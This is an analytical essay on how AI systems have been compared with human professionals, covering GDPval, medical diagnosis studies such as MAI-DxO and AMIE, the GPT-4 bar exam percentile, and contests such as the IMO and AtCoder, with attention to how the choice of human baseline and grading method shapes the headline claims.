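OpenAI released the requests and reference files for the 220 tasks, so anyone can run a new model on them. It also released the prompt that improved GPT-5's formatting and put an automated grader on a public website, which can't grade 12 of the tasks. Outsiders who want human graders have to pay for them. At the study's estimate of $86 for an expert's first review of a task, 1,980 comparisons would cost about $170,000.

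The researchers didn't release the other 1,100 tasks, and they don't list the graders' individual rankings among what they made public. Without the rankings, an outsider can't recompute the 47.6% or check whether a few generous graders account for much of it, and would need a new round of grading to test the result.

OpenAI could use the unpublished tasks to check for contamination. If a newer model did much better on the 220 public tasks than on the unpublished ones, that would be a sign of it. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) made a simpler check in *Joules-to-GDP*. They ran five freely downloadable models on the public tasks and found no output that exactly matched an expert's file, but they acknowledge that this doesn't establish what was in the training data.

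### Replacing expert graders with AI

Grading each model takes a working year of expert time, which is a strong reason to let AI do it. OpenAI's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less than the experts agreed with each other. Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because two graders choosing at random between two deliverables would agree half the time.

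Chance agreement is even higher when one side usually wins. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. If two graders each picked its work at random 12.5% of the time, they would still agree on 78% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weaker models. The automated grader matched human judgement less well on capable OpenAI models, whose results OpenAI has most reason to advertise. This fits the known bias of AI graders towards models from their own family.

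Reported scores have risen far above Claude's 47.6%. Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists scores from April 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 84.9%. Mint doesn't say whether people or a model graded the work, whether the figures include ties, or whether they come from the public leaderboard, where Epoch AI says experts compare the work blind. If experts did the grading, professionals now lose to or tie with the best model on most of these tasks. If an OpenAI model did it, GPT-5.5's 4.6-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 could be partly due to bias towards OpenAI's models.

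Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, has its own variant called GDPval-AA. According to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,846 on the second version of GDPval-AA and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1,735. These scores look like chess ratings, which rise when a player beats other rated players, and can't be percentages of comparisons won against a professional. On the chess scale, Opus 5.5's 111-point lead would mean winning about 65% of the time against Fable 5.1.

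A rating like this can show which of two models does better work, but judging whether either one matches a professional would also require a rating for the professionals' deliverables, which Business Today doesn't report.

| Reported | Model | Score | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% wins or ties | Human experts |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Mint doesn't say |
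| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | Mint doesn't say |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | Mint doesn't say |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (GDPval-AA v2) | 1,846 | Business Today doesn't say |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (GDPval-AA v2) | 1,735 | Business Today doesn't say |

Zeinali and colleagues tested an AI judge on the 220 public tasks. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, the task, a scoring guide and the two deliverables with the names removed. Human experts then reviewed 32 comparisons without knowing which deliverable was which, and agreed with the judge on 23 of them (71.9%). With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 55% to 85%.

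The researchers also compared this judge with two others, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. Depending on the pair, the judges gave exactly the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time. This doesn't show that they are as reliable as OpenAI's human graders, whose agreement rate was 70.8%, because the two studies calculate agreement differently. AI judges could also agree because they make the same mistakes, such as preferring longer or tidier documents.

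Some of the variation comes from the models doing the tasks. Zeinali and colleagues had GLM 5.2, the strongest of their five models, do each of the 220 tasks twice. The judge reached the same verdict on both attempts for 171 tasks. For the other 49, the judge found that only one of the two attempts matched the professional.

Their most useful finding comes from a second set of deliverables for the same tasks, produced by professionals who had used Claude. GLM 5.2 matched or beat these about half as often as it matched or beat the work of professionals who had no AI help, and the assisted professionals took about 23% less time on average than the unassisted ones. Different people produced the two sets, so some of the gap may come from differences in skill. But many professionals now use AI at work, and an employer deciding whether to automate a task needs to know how the system compares with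 them. GDPval's main results compare AI systems with professionals who worked without AI, which is an easier test.

### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic's best-known comparison with engineers uses its own hiring test. *Coding and Research Capabilities*, a secondary summary of AI test results, reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored higher on this test than any job candidate ever had. Applicants are a good human baseline in one respect, because they have a strong reason to try hard. The best candidate's score is also a much higher bar than the median.

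The model reached this score with "parallel compute", meaning it made several attempts at once and the system then selected or combined them. A candidate submits one solution. The comparison is fair if candidates can also try several ideas during the test, measure the results and keep the best, but not if picking the best attempt requires the examiner's scoring key.

According to the summary, the model also matched the top human performance when the model had no time limit. If the best candidate had a time limit, a fair comparison would give engineers unlimited time too. A model might beat every candidate in a short test but lose to many of them in a test that lasted a weekend.

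A hiring test also measures something narrower than the job. Companies use such tests because people who do well on them tend to become good engineers, but the same may not be true of models. People who do well usually also know how to choose what to work on and how to ask for help, so the test doesn't have to measure those abilities directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published ten months after Opus 4.5's release, describes the newer model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

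Product announcements contain looser comparisons. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a tester who used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, "work that would have taken an engineering team weeks". The team's time is only an estimate, though it may well be right. A proper test would give a team the same migration and have someone check both versions for errors.

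### Published research code as the human baseline

Researchers can also compare AI with specialists without recruiting anyone, by using work the specialists have already published. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, does this for computer science. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the procedure. The Berkeley researchers take a published paper and its released code, then delete the part that implements the paper's main contribution. An AI agent gets five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that performs better than the original.

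Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 tasks (58%). Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 each succeeded on 26, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 24 and GPT-6 Astra on 22. With 48 tasks, the 95% interval for the top score is about 44% to 72%, so the models' order could easily change on another set of papers.

This human baseline is unusually easy to trace, because outsiders can look up the papers and see who wrote the code. The authors were specialists working on their own problems, without a five-hour limit. They weren't competing with an agent, though, and researchers often stop improving their code once it demonstrates the idea, while the agent's only goal is to beat that code. The authors also had to find the problem and think of an approach, whereas the agent starts with a defined gap in a program built around the solution. Some of the papers may also have been in the models' training data, and cutting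 off the internet doesn't remove what a model has memorised.

*RE-Bench*, an earlier benchmark, avoids some of these problems by comparing agents with human experts who have the same amount of time. This requires recruiting experts for every task. It also measures something different, because an agent could beat an expert who has an afternoon and still fall short of code that a research group spent a year on.

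## Tests against translators and doctors

In March 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They paid bilingual people to score translations of sentences from a standard test set, some by the system and some by professionals, against the Chinese originals. The researchers defined "human parity" as no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores, and they found none. Under that definition, a less sensitive test makes parity easier to reach. The raters weren't professional translators, and they judged each sentence without seeing the rest of the article.

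Microsoft also released the translations, so other researchers could retest them. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed them to professional translators. The translators had no clear preference between the human and machine versions when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, but they preferred the human version when they judged whole articles. A system that translates the same name two different ways can get each sentence nearly right and still produce a confusing article.

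*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) examined the Chinese source texts. About half were English texts that translators had put into Chinese for the test set. Translated prose tends to be simpler than prose by native writers, so it is easier to translate again. On texts originally written in Chinese, the human translators did better than the system. Professional raters also saw a wider gap than non-experts did.

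All three studies used the same system output. Better raters, more context and texts originally written in Chinese were enough to overturn the claim of parity. Outsiders could make these changes only because Microsoft had shared its data.

### A breast-screening result that outsiders couldn't reproduce

Google researchers withheld much more when they compared an AI system with radiologists. In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (*Nature*, 2020), McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues reported that the system read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) more accurately than radiologists did.

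Later that year, *Nature* published an objection by Haibe-Kains and colleagues. They argued that other scientists couldn't reproduce the result without the code and a fuller account of how Google had trained the system, and that this undermined its scientific value. The Google researchers replied that they weren't free to share all the patient data and that their code depended heavily on the company's internal software. They also published more details of their method.

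The point about patient data is strong, because hospitals share scans under conditions that a company can't waive. But it doesn't explain why the code had to stay private, since code can be published without any scans. Even without the code, outsiders could have tested whether the system outperformed radiologists by giving both the same new scans, if Google had let them use the finished system.

### Doctors working alone

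Microsoft's best-known comparison with doctors involves MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), software that has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading one, and a third objects to expensive tests.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The system or a doctor starts with two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions and order tests before committing to one diagnosis. A second language model has the full case file and answers each request. If the real patient never had a requested test, this model makes up a plausible result, because a blank answer would reveal that the test did not lead to the diagnosis. A third model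 marks the diagnosis out of five, and four or more counts as correct.

| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's claim that the system was four times as accurate as doctors is based on the limited-budget version, which also spent less than the doctors did. The best doctor scored 41%, lower than GPT-4o.

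The marking model was also o3, which raises the concern that AI graders favour models from their own family. In-house physicians marked 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with o3 on only five. They thought o3 had been too strict on four of those, so errors on that scale can't explain a 60-point gap.

The choice of doctors and their working conditions matter much more. Microsoft recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. All were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals. They attempted only the 56 newest cases, which the developers had kept hidden while building the system. The AI systems tended to do slightly better on these cases than on the full set, so limiting the doctors to them didn't give the AI systems an unfair advantage.

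Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The doctors also had no colleagues or textbooks to consult, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out. The researchers were right to ban web searches, because the cases and their answers are online. But they could have supplied textbooks and clinical guidelines offline without giving the answers away.

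The instructions may also have encouraged the doctors to hurry. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study period. On average, each doctor completed 36 cases and spent 11.8 minutes on each. A doctor trying to do well on a single baffling case would probably spend longer.

Comparing the system with generalists causes a deeper problem. Nori and colleagues give the example of a complex cancer, where a primary care doctor is supposed to form a first hypothesis and send the patient to the right specialist, who orders the advanced tests. On this benchmark, a doctor who knew which specialist to call but couldn't name the disease would get no credit. The researchers ask whether such systems should be compared with individual doctors or hospital-like teams, and say no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of cases.

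The study also included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so it couldn't measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. In ordinary practice, where most coughs have minor causes, a tendency to suspect rare diseases could lead to many unnecessary tests.

### What Microsoft changed in 2026

On 22 October 2026 *Science* published a larger, peer-reviewed version of the study. It keeps the 304 journal cases and adds 325 from a database of emergency patients who were later admitted to hospital. The system now runs on GPT-5. Most importantly for the comparison, some of the doctors now had reference materials. These included textbooks and the internet, according to Lapid in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*.

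*Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that the system scored 83.2% on the journal cases, compared with 36.1% for doctors with reference materials and 22% for doctors without them. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* says that the doctors also had reference materials for the emergency cases.

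The headline ratio depends on which of these human scores is used. The system was 3.8 times as accurate as doctors without references, 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with them, and 1.7 times as accurate as doctors on the emergency cases.

With internet access, a doctor might have found the published case, which is the risk the 2025 ban was meant to prevent. If any did, the 36.1% overstates the doctors' skill, so this can't explain why the system did better.

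Google DeepMind found a similar benefit from reference books when it tested primary care doctors with and without them on 600 questions about medicines, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*.

| Test | Doctors without references | Doctors with references | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases (Microsoft) | 22% | 36.1% | 83.2% |
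| Questions about medicines (Google DeepMind) | 48.3% | 61.3% | 73.3% |

Reference materials raised doctors' scores by 13 or 14 points in both tests, assuming the doctors with and without them were equally able. This cut the AI's lead from 25 points to 12 on the questions about medicines, but still left it 47 points ahead on the journal cases. Microsoft's result is therefore more robust than the 2025 study could show, although "four times" was not a good summary of it.

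The new version still left out specialists and medical teams, who would normally handle such cases, as UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes. A rough calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose five generalists with reference materials work separately, each has a 36.1% chance of solving any case, and their successes are independent. At least one would then find the right diagnosis in 1 − 0.639⁵, or about 89%, of cases. Real doctors tend to fail on the same hard cases, and a team would have to recognise which member was right, so a real team of generalists would score lower, perhaps much lower. A team with the right specialist might do far better. Microsoft compared a simulated panel with single doctors, so its study doesn't show how the system compares with a real panel.

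The evidence supports the claim that, on written cases with a definite answer, the system is much better than a generalist working alone. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, went beyond that evidence when he called the result a step toward "medical superintelligence".

### How much the orchestrator adds

Microsoft also published results that make its product look less impressive. GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the journal cases at an estimated $8,400 per case. According to UA.News, the orchestrator raised the score by only about four points but cut the cost by about $3,000. On the emergency cases, it made no significant difference to accuracy or cost.

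The newer GPT-5.5 gained more from the orchestrator on the journal cases, where Inc. Russia reports that its score rose from 72% to almost 87%. The orchestrator again did not raise its score on the emergency cases, which was about 85% with or without it. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 did worse than the older GPT-5 on the journal cases. A developer could therefore make GPT-5.5 look better or worse than its predecessor by choosing the harness, and the same choice could change its lead over doctors by 15 points.

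As in GDPval's main results, the doctors in the 2025 study worked without AI, because the researchers wanted to measure what doctors can do on their own. A hospital would also want to know whether MAI-DxO alone does better than a doctor using a general-purpose model.

Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the reference diagnosis, the answer that counts as right, in 13. If those 71 were typical and nobody corrected the others, about 18% of the remaining reference diagnoses would be wrong, and a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82% on those cases. A system that scored 80% would then be close to perfect, or would sometimes be repeating the hospital's mistakes. If the reviewers chose cases that already looked doubtful, the error rate in the rest would be lower.

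The second set is closer to ordinary medicine than the journal's puzzles, but it isn't a sample of all emergency department patients. The researchers chose patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and all of them had been ill enough to be admitted.

### Google's consultations with actors

Google compared AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a system that interviews patients, with primary care doctors. In the first large comparison, trained actors played patients and held text chats with both AMIE and the doctors, in random order and without being told which was which. Specialist doctors, who weren't told either, then rated the consultations. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE did about as well as primary care doctors in this and later studies with actors, and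 in some respects better.

The actors didn't know when they were talking to AMIE, so they couldn't give it more helpful answers out of enthusiasm for AI. They also presented the same illness to AMIE and the doctors, which real patients can't do. Medical schools have long examined students this way.

The test's weakness is that it was run by text chat. Both sides used the same interface, but a language model always works in text, whereas doctors usually talk to patients, watch them and examine them. In a chat, a doctor can't see that someone is short of breath and has to think to ask. A doctor who types slowly can also ask fewer questions. The actors' written answers leave out tone of voice and the hesitation that, in a real patient, can be as informative as the answer.

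A later version of AMIE could read medical images. TechRider.ro's *Inteligența artificială de la Google depășește medicii în diagnosticarea erupțiilor cutanate*, a Romanian article based on a report in *Nature*, reports that 25 actors performed 105 scenarios with the system and with human doctors. Eighteen specialists judged the results and generally found AMIE's diagnoses more accurate. Dan Zeltzer, a digital health researcher at Tel Aviv University, objected that the paper didn't include the code or the prompts, so other researchers couldn't reproduce the system. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had made much the same complaint about breast screening five years earlier.

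Google has since tested a related system, the AI co-clinician, over live audio and video. Ten doctors played patients in 120 simulated visits based on 20 scenarios. This time, experienced physicians outperformed the AI. The Decoder reports that the physicians were particularly strong at spotting warning signs and guiding physical examinations.

Doctors lost to AI in the text comparison and won in the video comparison, but the two used different AI systems and scenarios, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference. A study that tested the same doctors and the same system in both formats would show how much the format matters. Google published a comparison that its system lost, but the same account also showed the system beating GPT-5.4 and another AI tool. As with OpenAI's second place on GDPval, a loss to people may do a developer little harm when it comes alongside a win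 over competitors.

### AMIE with real patients

In 2025 Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, tried AMIE with real patients. They registered the study in advance on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov. Patients who had booked an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic chatted with AMIE in writing up to five days beforehand. A doctor watched every chat and could stop it.

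Brodeur and colleagues report that no chat met the criteria for stopping. Ninety-eight patients completed both the chat and the appointment, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. The supervising doctors noted one hallucination (a false statement by the model) and clarified points in five cases.

Every patient in this single-arm study used AMIE. Without a group of patients who had only the usual appointment, the study can't show that AMIE improved anyone's health or saved the clinic time. It was designed mainly to test whether the conversations were safe and practical, and the comparison with doctors was secondary.

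For that comparison, three independent clinicians rated the lists of possible diagnoses and the treatment plans without knowing whether each came from AMIE or the doctor. They found no significant difference in the overall quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6) or the safety of the plans. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

These doctors had far better conditions than the ones in Microsoft's study. They could examine the patient and read the full medical record, which AMIE could not do. They also received a transcript of the AMIE chat, including its list of possible diagnoses. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, in 44 cases a doctor confirmed reading AMIE's report before the appointment. Some of the diagnoses on the doctors' lists may therefore have come from AMIE.

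So the result doesn't show that AMIE is as good as a doctor working without it. Extra information and AMIE's help both raised the doctors' ratings, so it is impressive that AMIE's diagnoses weren't clearly worse. But with fewer than 100 patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Readers could also misinterpret AMIE's accuracy figures. Its list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. The final diagnosis was among the first three in 75% of cases and came first in 56%. The 56% figure is the most comparable to Microsoft's score for MAI-DxO, which had to give a single diagnosis. Even so, the comparison doesn't show that MAI-DxO is better at diagnosis, because it worked on completed case files and could order any test.

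The patients weren't typical of the public either. They had to speak English, already belong to the clinic and use a computer rather than a phone, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

### What peer review changed

The journal version of Microsoft's study is a better comparison than the 2025 preprint, which was released before peer review. For the journal version, Microsoft gave doctors reference materials and added more ordinary cases. But it isn't clear that the reviewers prompted these changes. Nori and colleagues had already listed the ban on search engines and the unusual cases as limitations in the preprint, and journalists had criticised the treatment of the doctors. Microsoft may have planned the new experiments before any reviewer saw the paper.

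Reviewers could do even less about the design of the AMIE clinic study. Google and the hospital had fixed the protocol and treated all the patients before the paper reached *The Lancet*, which published it in October 2026. By then, reviewers can ask for clearer denominators or more cautious wording, but they can't add a control group. The March preprint already contained the main safety result and the finding that the doctors' plans were more practical. The hospital's ethics approval and the public registration probably did more to shape the study, since both came before the first patient.

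The older cases also suggest that peer review matters less than access to a study's materials. Microsoft's translation paper was a preprint, and outsiders overturned its conclusion within months because they had the data. Google's breast-screening paper had passed review at *Nature*, yet outsiders couldn't reproduce it. Microsoft says it plans to give researchers access to its diagnostic benchmark, which would let them test other AI systems on the same cases and recruit specialists or teams to see whether the AI still outperforms them. To re-examine the existing comparison, they would also need each doctor's questions, test orders and diagnoses.

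Microsoft's next study, also with Beth Israel Deaconess, is due to test MAI-DxO on patients who agree to use it alongside their normal care. Researchers will compare its recommendations with those of doctors. If these doctors are the ones treating the patients, they will be able to examine the patients and consult specialists and colleagues, none of which the doctors in the 2025 comparison could do.

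## Exams and contests designed for people

A developer that uses a professional exam or a contest gets its human scores free, whereas Microsoft and Google had to recruit and supervise doctors. The people who took the exam or entered the contest tried hard because a licence or a medal depended on it, and the public knows roughly what a pass or a gold medal means. A contest may also have an organiser, independent of the developer, who sets the rules and marks the answers.

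But exams have the same weakness as Anthropic's hiring test, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in a language model. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, which put it at about the 89th percentile. On the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for pupils in tenth grade and below, it scored 30 out of 150, far lower than anyone would expect from a pupil with 700 on the SAT. A correct answer on the AMC 10 scores 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer 0, so a pupil who left all 25 questions blank would have scored 37.5.

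### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

The best-known result in the same report is from the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Half the marks are for multiple-choice questions and half for essays. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI announced was in the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the dispute over that percentile shows how much a human baseline depends on which people it includes.

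Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of OpenAI's percentile for GPT-4. OpenAI cited none, and the body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Illinois published them for its own similar exam until 2019. Its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, close to OpenAI's figure.

Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Repeaters score much lower than first-time takers, so the same score earns a higher percentile in February. On the Illinois chart for July, GPT-4's score falls to about the 68th percentile.

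About 23% of July candidates are repeaters too, so Martínez next estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time candidates alone. Their average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8. The examiners scale the essays to match, which gives an average total of 287.6. He assumed that scores follow a normal distribution and worked out its spread from New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate. The standard deviation comes to about 35 points, so GPT-4 was

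(298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30

standard deviations above the average, at the 62nd percentile.

Not everyone who takes the exam becomes a lawyer. In most states that use it, the pass mark is 270, and under the same assumptions about 31% of first-time candidates score below that. Out of every 100 first-time candidates, GPT-4 therefore beat 62, but 31 of those had failed. It beat only 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract says 48%, but his results tables agree with this calculation.)

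| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Each row describes the same answers. "Top 10% of test takers" was roughly true of one group, but most readers would have assumed it meant a typical group of future lawyers.

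The essays are the part of the exam most like a lawyer's work, but their marks are the least certain. Lawyers on the research team that ran the exam for OpenAI marked them without the official marking guide, by comparing them with good answers that Maryland published. At first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. If their marks were nine points too generous, GPT-4's essay score drops from the 42nd percentile among first-time candidates to about the 24th.

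Martínez was able to replicate the multiple-choice result. In his rerun, GPT-4 got 75.6% of answers right, against 75.7% originally. Changing the prompt made a larger difference. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples, scores that put it at the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time candidates.

The researchers who ran the original exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Their main claim was that GPT-4 had passed, and Martínez accepts that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong to change this. Passing is also a more meaningful result than a high percentile, which partly reflects who kept studying, because candidates gain little professionally from scoring far above 270.

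*Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, objects that OpenAI's documentation doesn't mention a contamination check for the bar exam. But according to the technical report, OpenAI scored the model on every exam with and without the questions it had seen, and reported the lower score.

### Kasparov's request for Deep Blue's logs

A match against a champion avoids the argument about percentiles, because everyone knows who the human is. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ points to 2½ in New York. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version the year before.

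IBM's team could study decades of Kasparov's published games, but he had almost no record of how the rebuilt Deep Blue played. In the second game, the machine passed up a chance to win pawns and made a quiet move that looked to Kasparov like a human grandmaster's. He suspected that a person had intervened and asked for the machine's logs, which showed the moves it had considered and how it had rated them. IBM didn't give him the logs during the match. It also declined his request for a rematch and retired the machine.

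IBM later put the logs on its website, so chess experts could check whether the program itself had preferred the disputed moves. No proof of human help has emerged. But IBM produced the logs itself. Running the machine again on the same position would have been stronger evidence, but outsiders had no access to a machine. They would also have needed the version that played the second game, because IBM's team could adjust the program between games.

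Deep Blue won two games, Kasparov won one, and they drew three, a score that two equal players could easily produce. A rematch would have given more evidence of which was stronger, but IBM already had a famous victory, and another match could only have put it at risk. Better programs running on ordinary computers eventually showed that machines could beat the best human players.

### AlphaStar's hands and eyes

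In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its system AlphaStar had beaten two professional StarCraft II players, 5–0 each. Players of this computer game build bases and command armies in real time, so a player who can give more orders per second has an advantage even with a worse plan.

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional. But an average over a whole game doesn't show how fast a player acts in a battle that lasts a few seconds. In short bursts, AlphaStar's rate rose above 1,000 a minute. Its orders were also precise, whereas many of a professional's clicks are repeats that have no effect. Players could study these bursts because DeepMind had released recordings of the games.

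The second complaint was that AlphaStar got detailed information at once about everything its units could see, while a human player sees one part of the battlefield in detail at a time and has to keep moving the view. DeepMind also trained a version that had to move its view around, and on the day of the announcement one of the two professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, beat it in a live match. That version had trained for less time, so its loss isn't an exact measure of how much the wider view had helped.

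DeepMind changed the conditions for the study it published in *Nature* that October. AlphaStar now had to move its view around the map and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. It also played all three of the game's factions, while the earlier version had played only one. Its opponents were players on the game's public European server, who didn't know which opponent was AlphaStar. It placed above 99.8% of ranked players.

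AlphaStar's ranking supports a more modest claim than "beats professionals", but supports it much better. But opponents who didn't know they were facing AlphaStar couldn't look for its weaknesses, so the ranking doesn't show how it would have done against a professional with a month to study its games.

### Two gold scores in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six new problems worth seven points each. Contestants write full proofs in two sittings of four and a half hours each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each said that a model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Of the 630 students, 67 won gold, according to GDN Online, and Dawn reports that five had perfect scores.

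IMO coordinators, who also mark the students' work, graded Google's proofs. Google DeepMind (2025) published a statement from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score and saying that graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. OpenAI instead had three former IMO medallists mark each of its proofs independently and agree on a score.

OpenAI also announced its result before Google DeepMind did. The Sizzle (2025) reports that OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei claimed the gold medal on the Saturday the competition ended, and that the head of the contest later cast doubt on the claim. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the IMO's board wanted AI companies to hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received their acclaim. Willison quotes Hassabis and the start of a reply from OpenAI's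 Noam Brown, who said his company had spoken to a board member before announcing.

Official marking mattered because 35 was the minimum score for gold. Losing one point for a gap in an argument would have made the medal silver. The former medallists were well qualified, but OpenAI had chosen them, and they didn't have the IMO's confidential marking scheme. But OpenAI published its proofs, so any mathematician could check them. That is good evidence that the model solved the problems, and somewhat weaker evidence that it earned a gold medal.

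Neither company said how much computing it had used. OpenAI's model followed many lines of reasoning at once, and GDN Online reports that Brown would only call the cost "very expensive". Dolinar cautioned that the organisers couldn't verify how much computing power the models used or rule out human involvement. Google's model did keep to the students' time limit. The year before, experts had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language for Google's systems, which then took two to three days.

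A time limit alone doesn't make the conditions equal when a company can run thousands of attempts at once. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that students who might not win even a bronze medal under the normal rules could reach gold if they worked as a team, had more time or submitted only their best attempts. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* also treats the AI medals as unofficial results on an approximation of the real exam.

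### Perfect scores in 2026

Students took the 2026 maths Olympiad in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that, within a week, two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), said their models had scored 100%. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits only RedNote.

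Xiaohongshu says the organisers received its solutions for grading, and it describes its score as a first under the IMO's "official judging process". If that is right, its claim is as well supported as Google's was in 2025. But so far this is the company's own account, whereas Google's announcement included a statement from the IMO's president confirming the score. Huawei's claim needs the same kind of confirmation.

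Medal colours are also a poor way to compare systems from different years, because the boundaries depend on how the students do. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives the gold boundary as 29, six points lower than in 2025, so a model with 35 points would have only just won gold in 2025 but won it comfortably in 2026. A perfect score avoids this problem, but it can't show how far above the test's hardest problem a system is.

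### A loss that OpenAI couldn't hide

OpenAI took a bigger risk in Tokyo in July 2025, at the World Tour Finals of AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests. The day before the contest, *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2025) advertised a "Humans vs AI" match against an OpenAI system. AtCoder streamed the contest on YouTube.

Contestants had ten hours to write a program for a single optimisation problem, which had no perfect solution, so the aim was to get as close as possible. They could resubmit every five minutes and see a provisional ranking. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* page, the final ranking came from running each contestant's last program on fresh inputs. A program that did well only on the inputs used for the provisional ranking would therefore drop.

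Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee, won the contest, and OpenAI's system came second, ahead of all the other finalists. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives his score as about 1.812 trillion points and the system's as about 1.655 trillion, a margin of 9.5%. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* reports that OpenAI called its second place a milestone.

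The defeat was mild, and OpenAI sponsored the event. But the company had agreed beforehand to compete in public, so a much worse result would also have become public.

OpenAI chose which contest to enter, however. Its AI nearly won one division of the finals in Tokyo, but spectators didn't see how it would have done in the algorithm division, where programs must find exact answers to mathematically difficult problems. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) says that OpenAI's models weren't good enough for that division in 2025.

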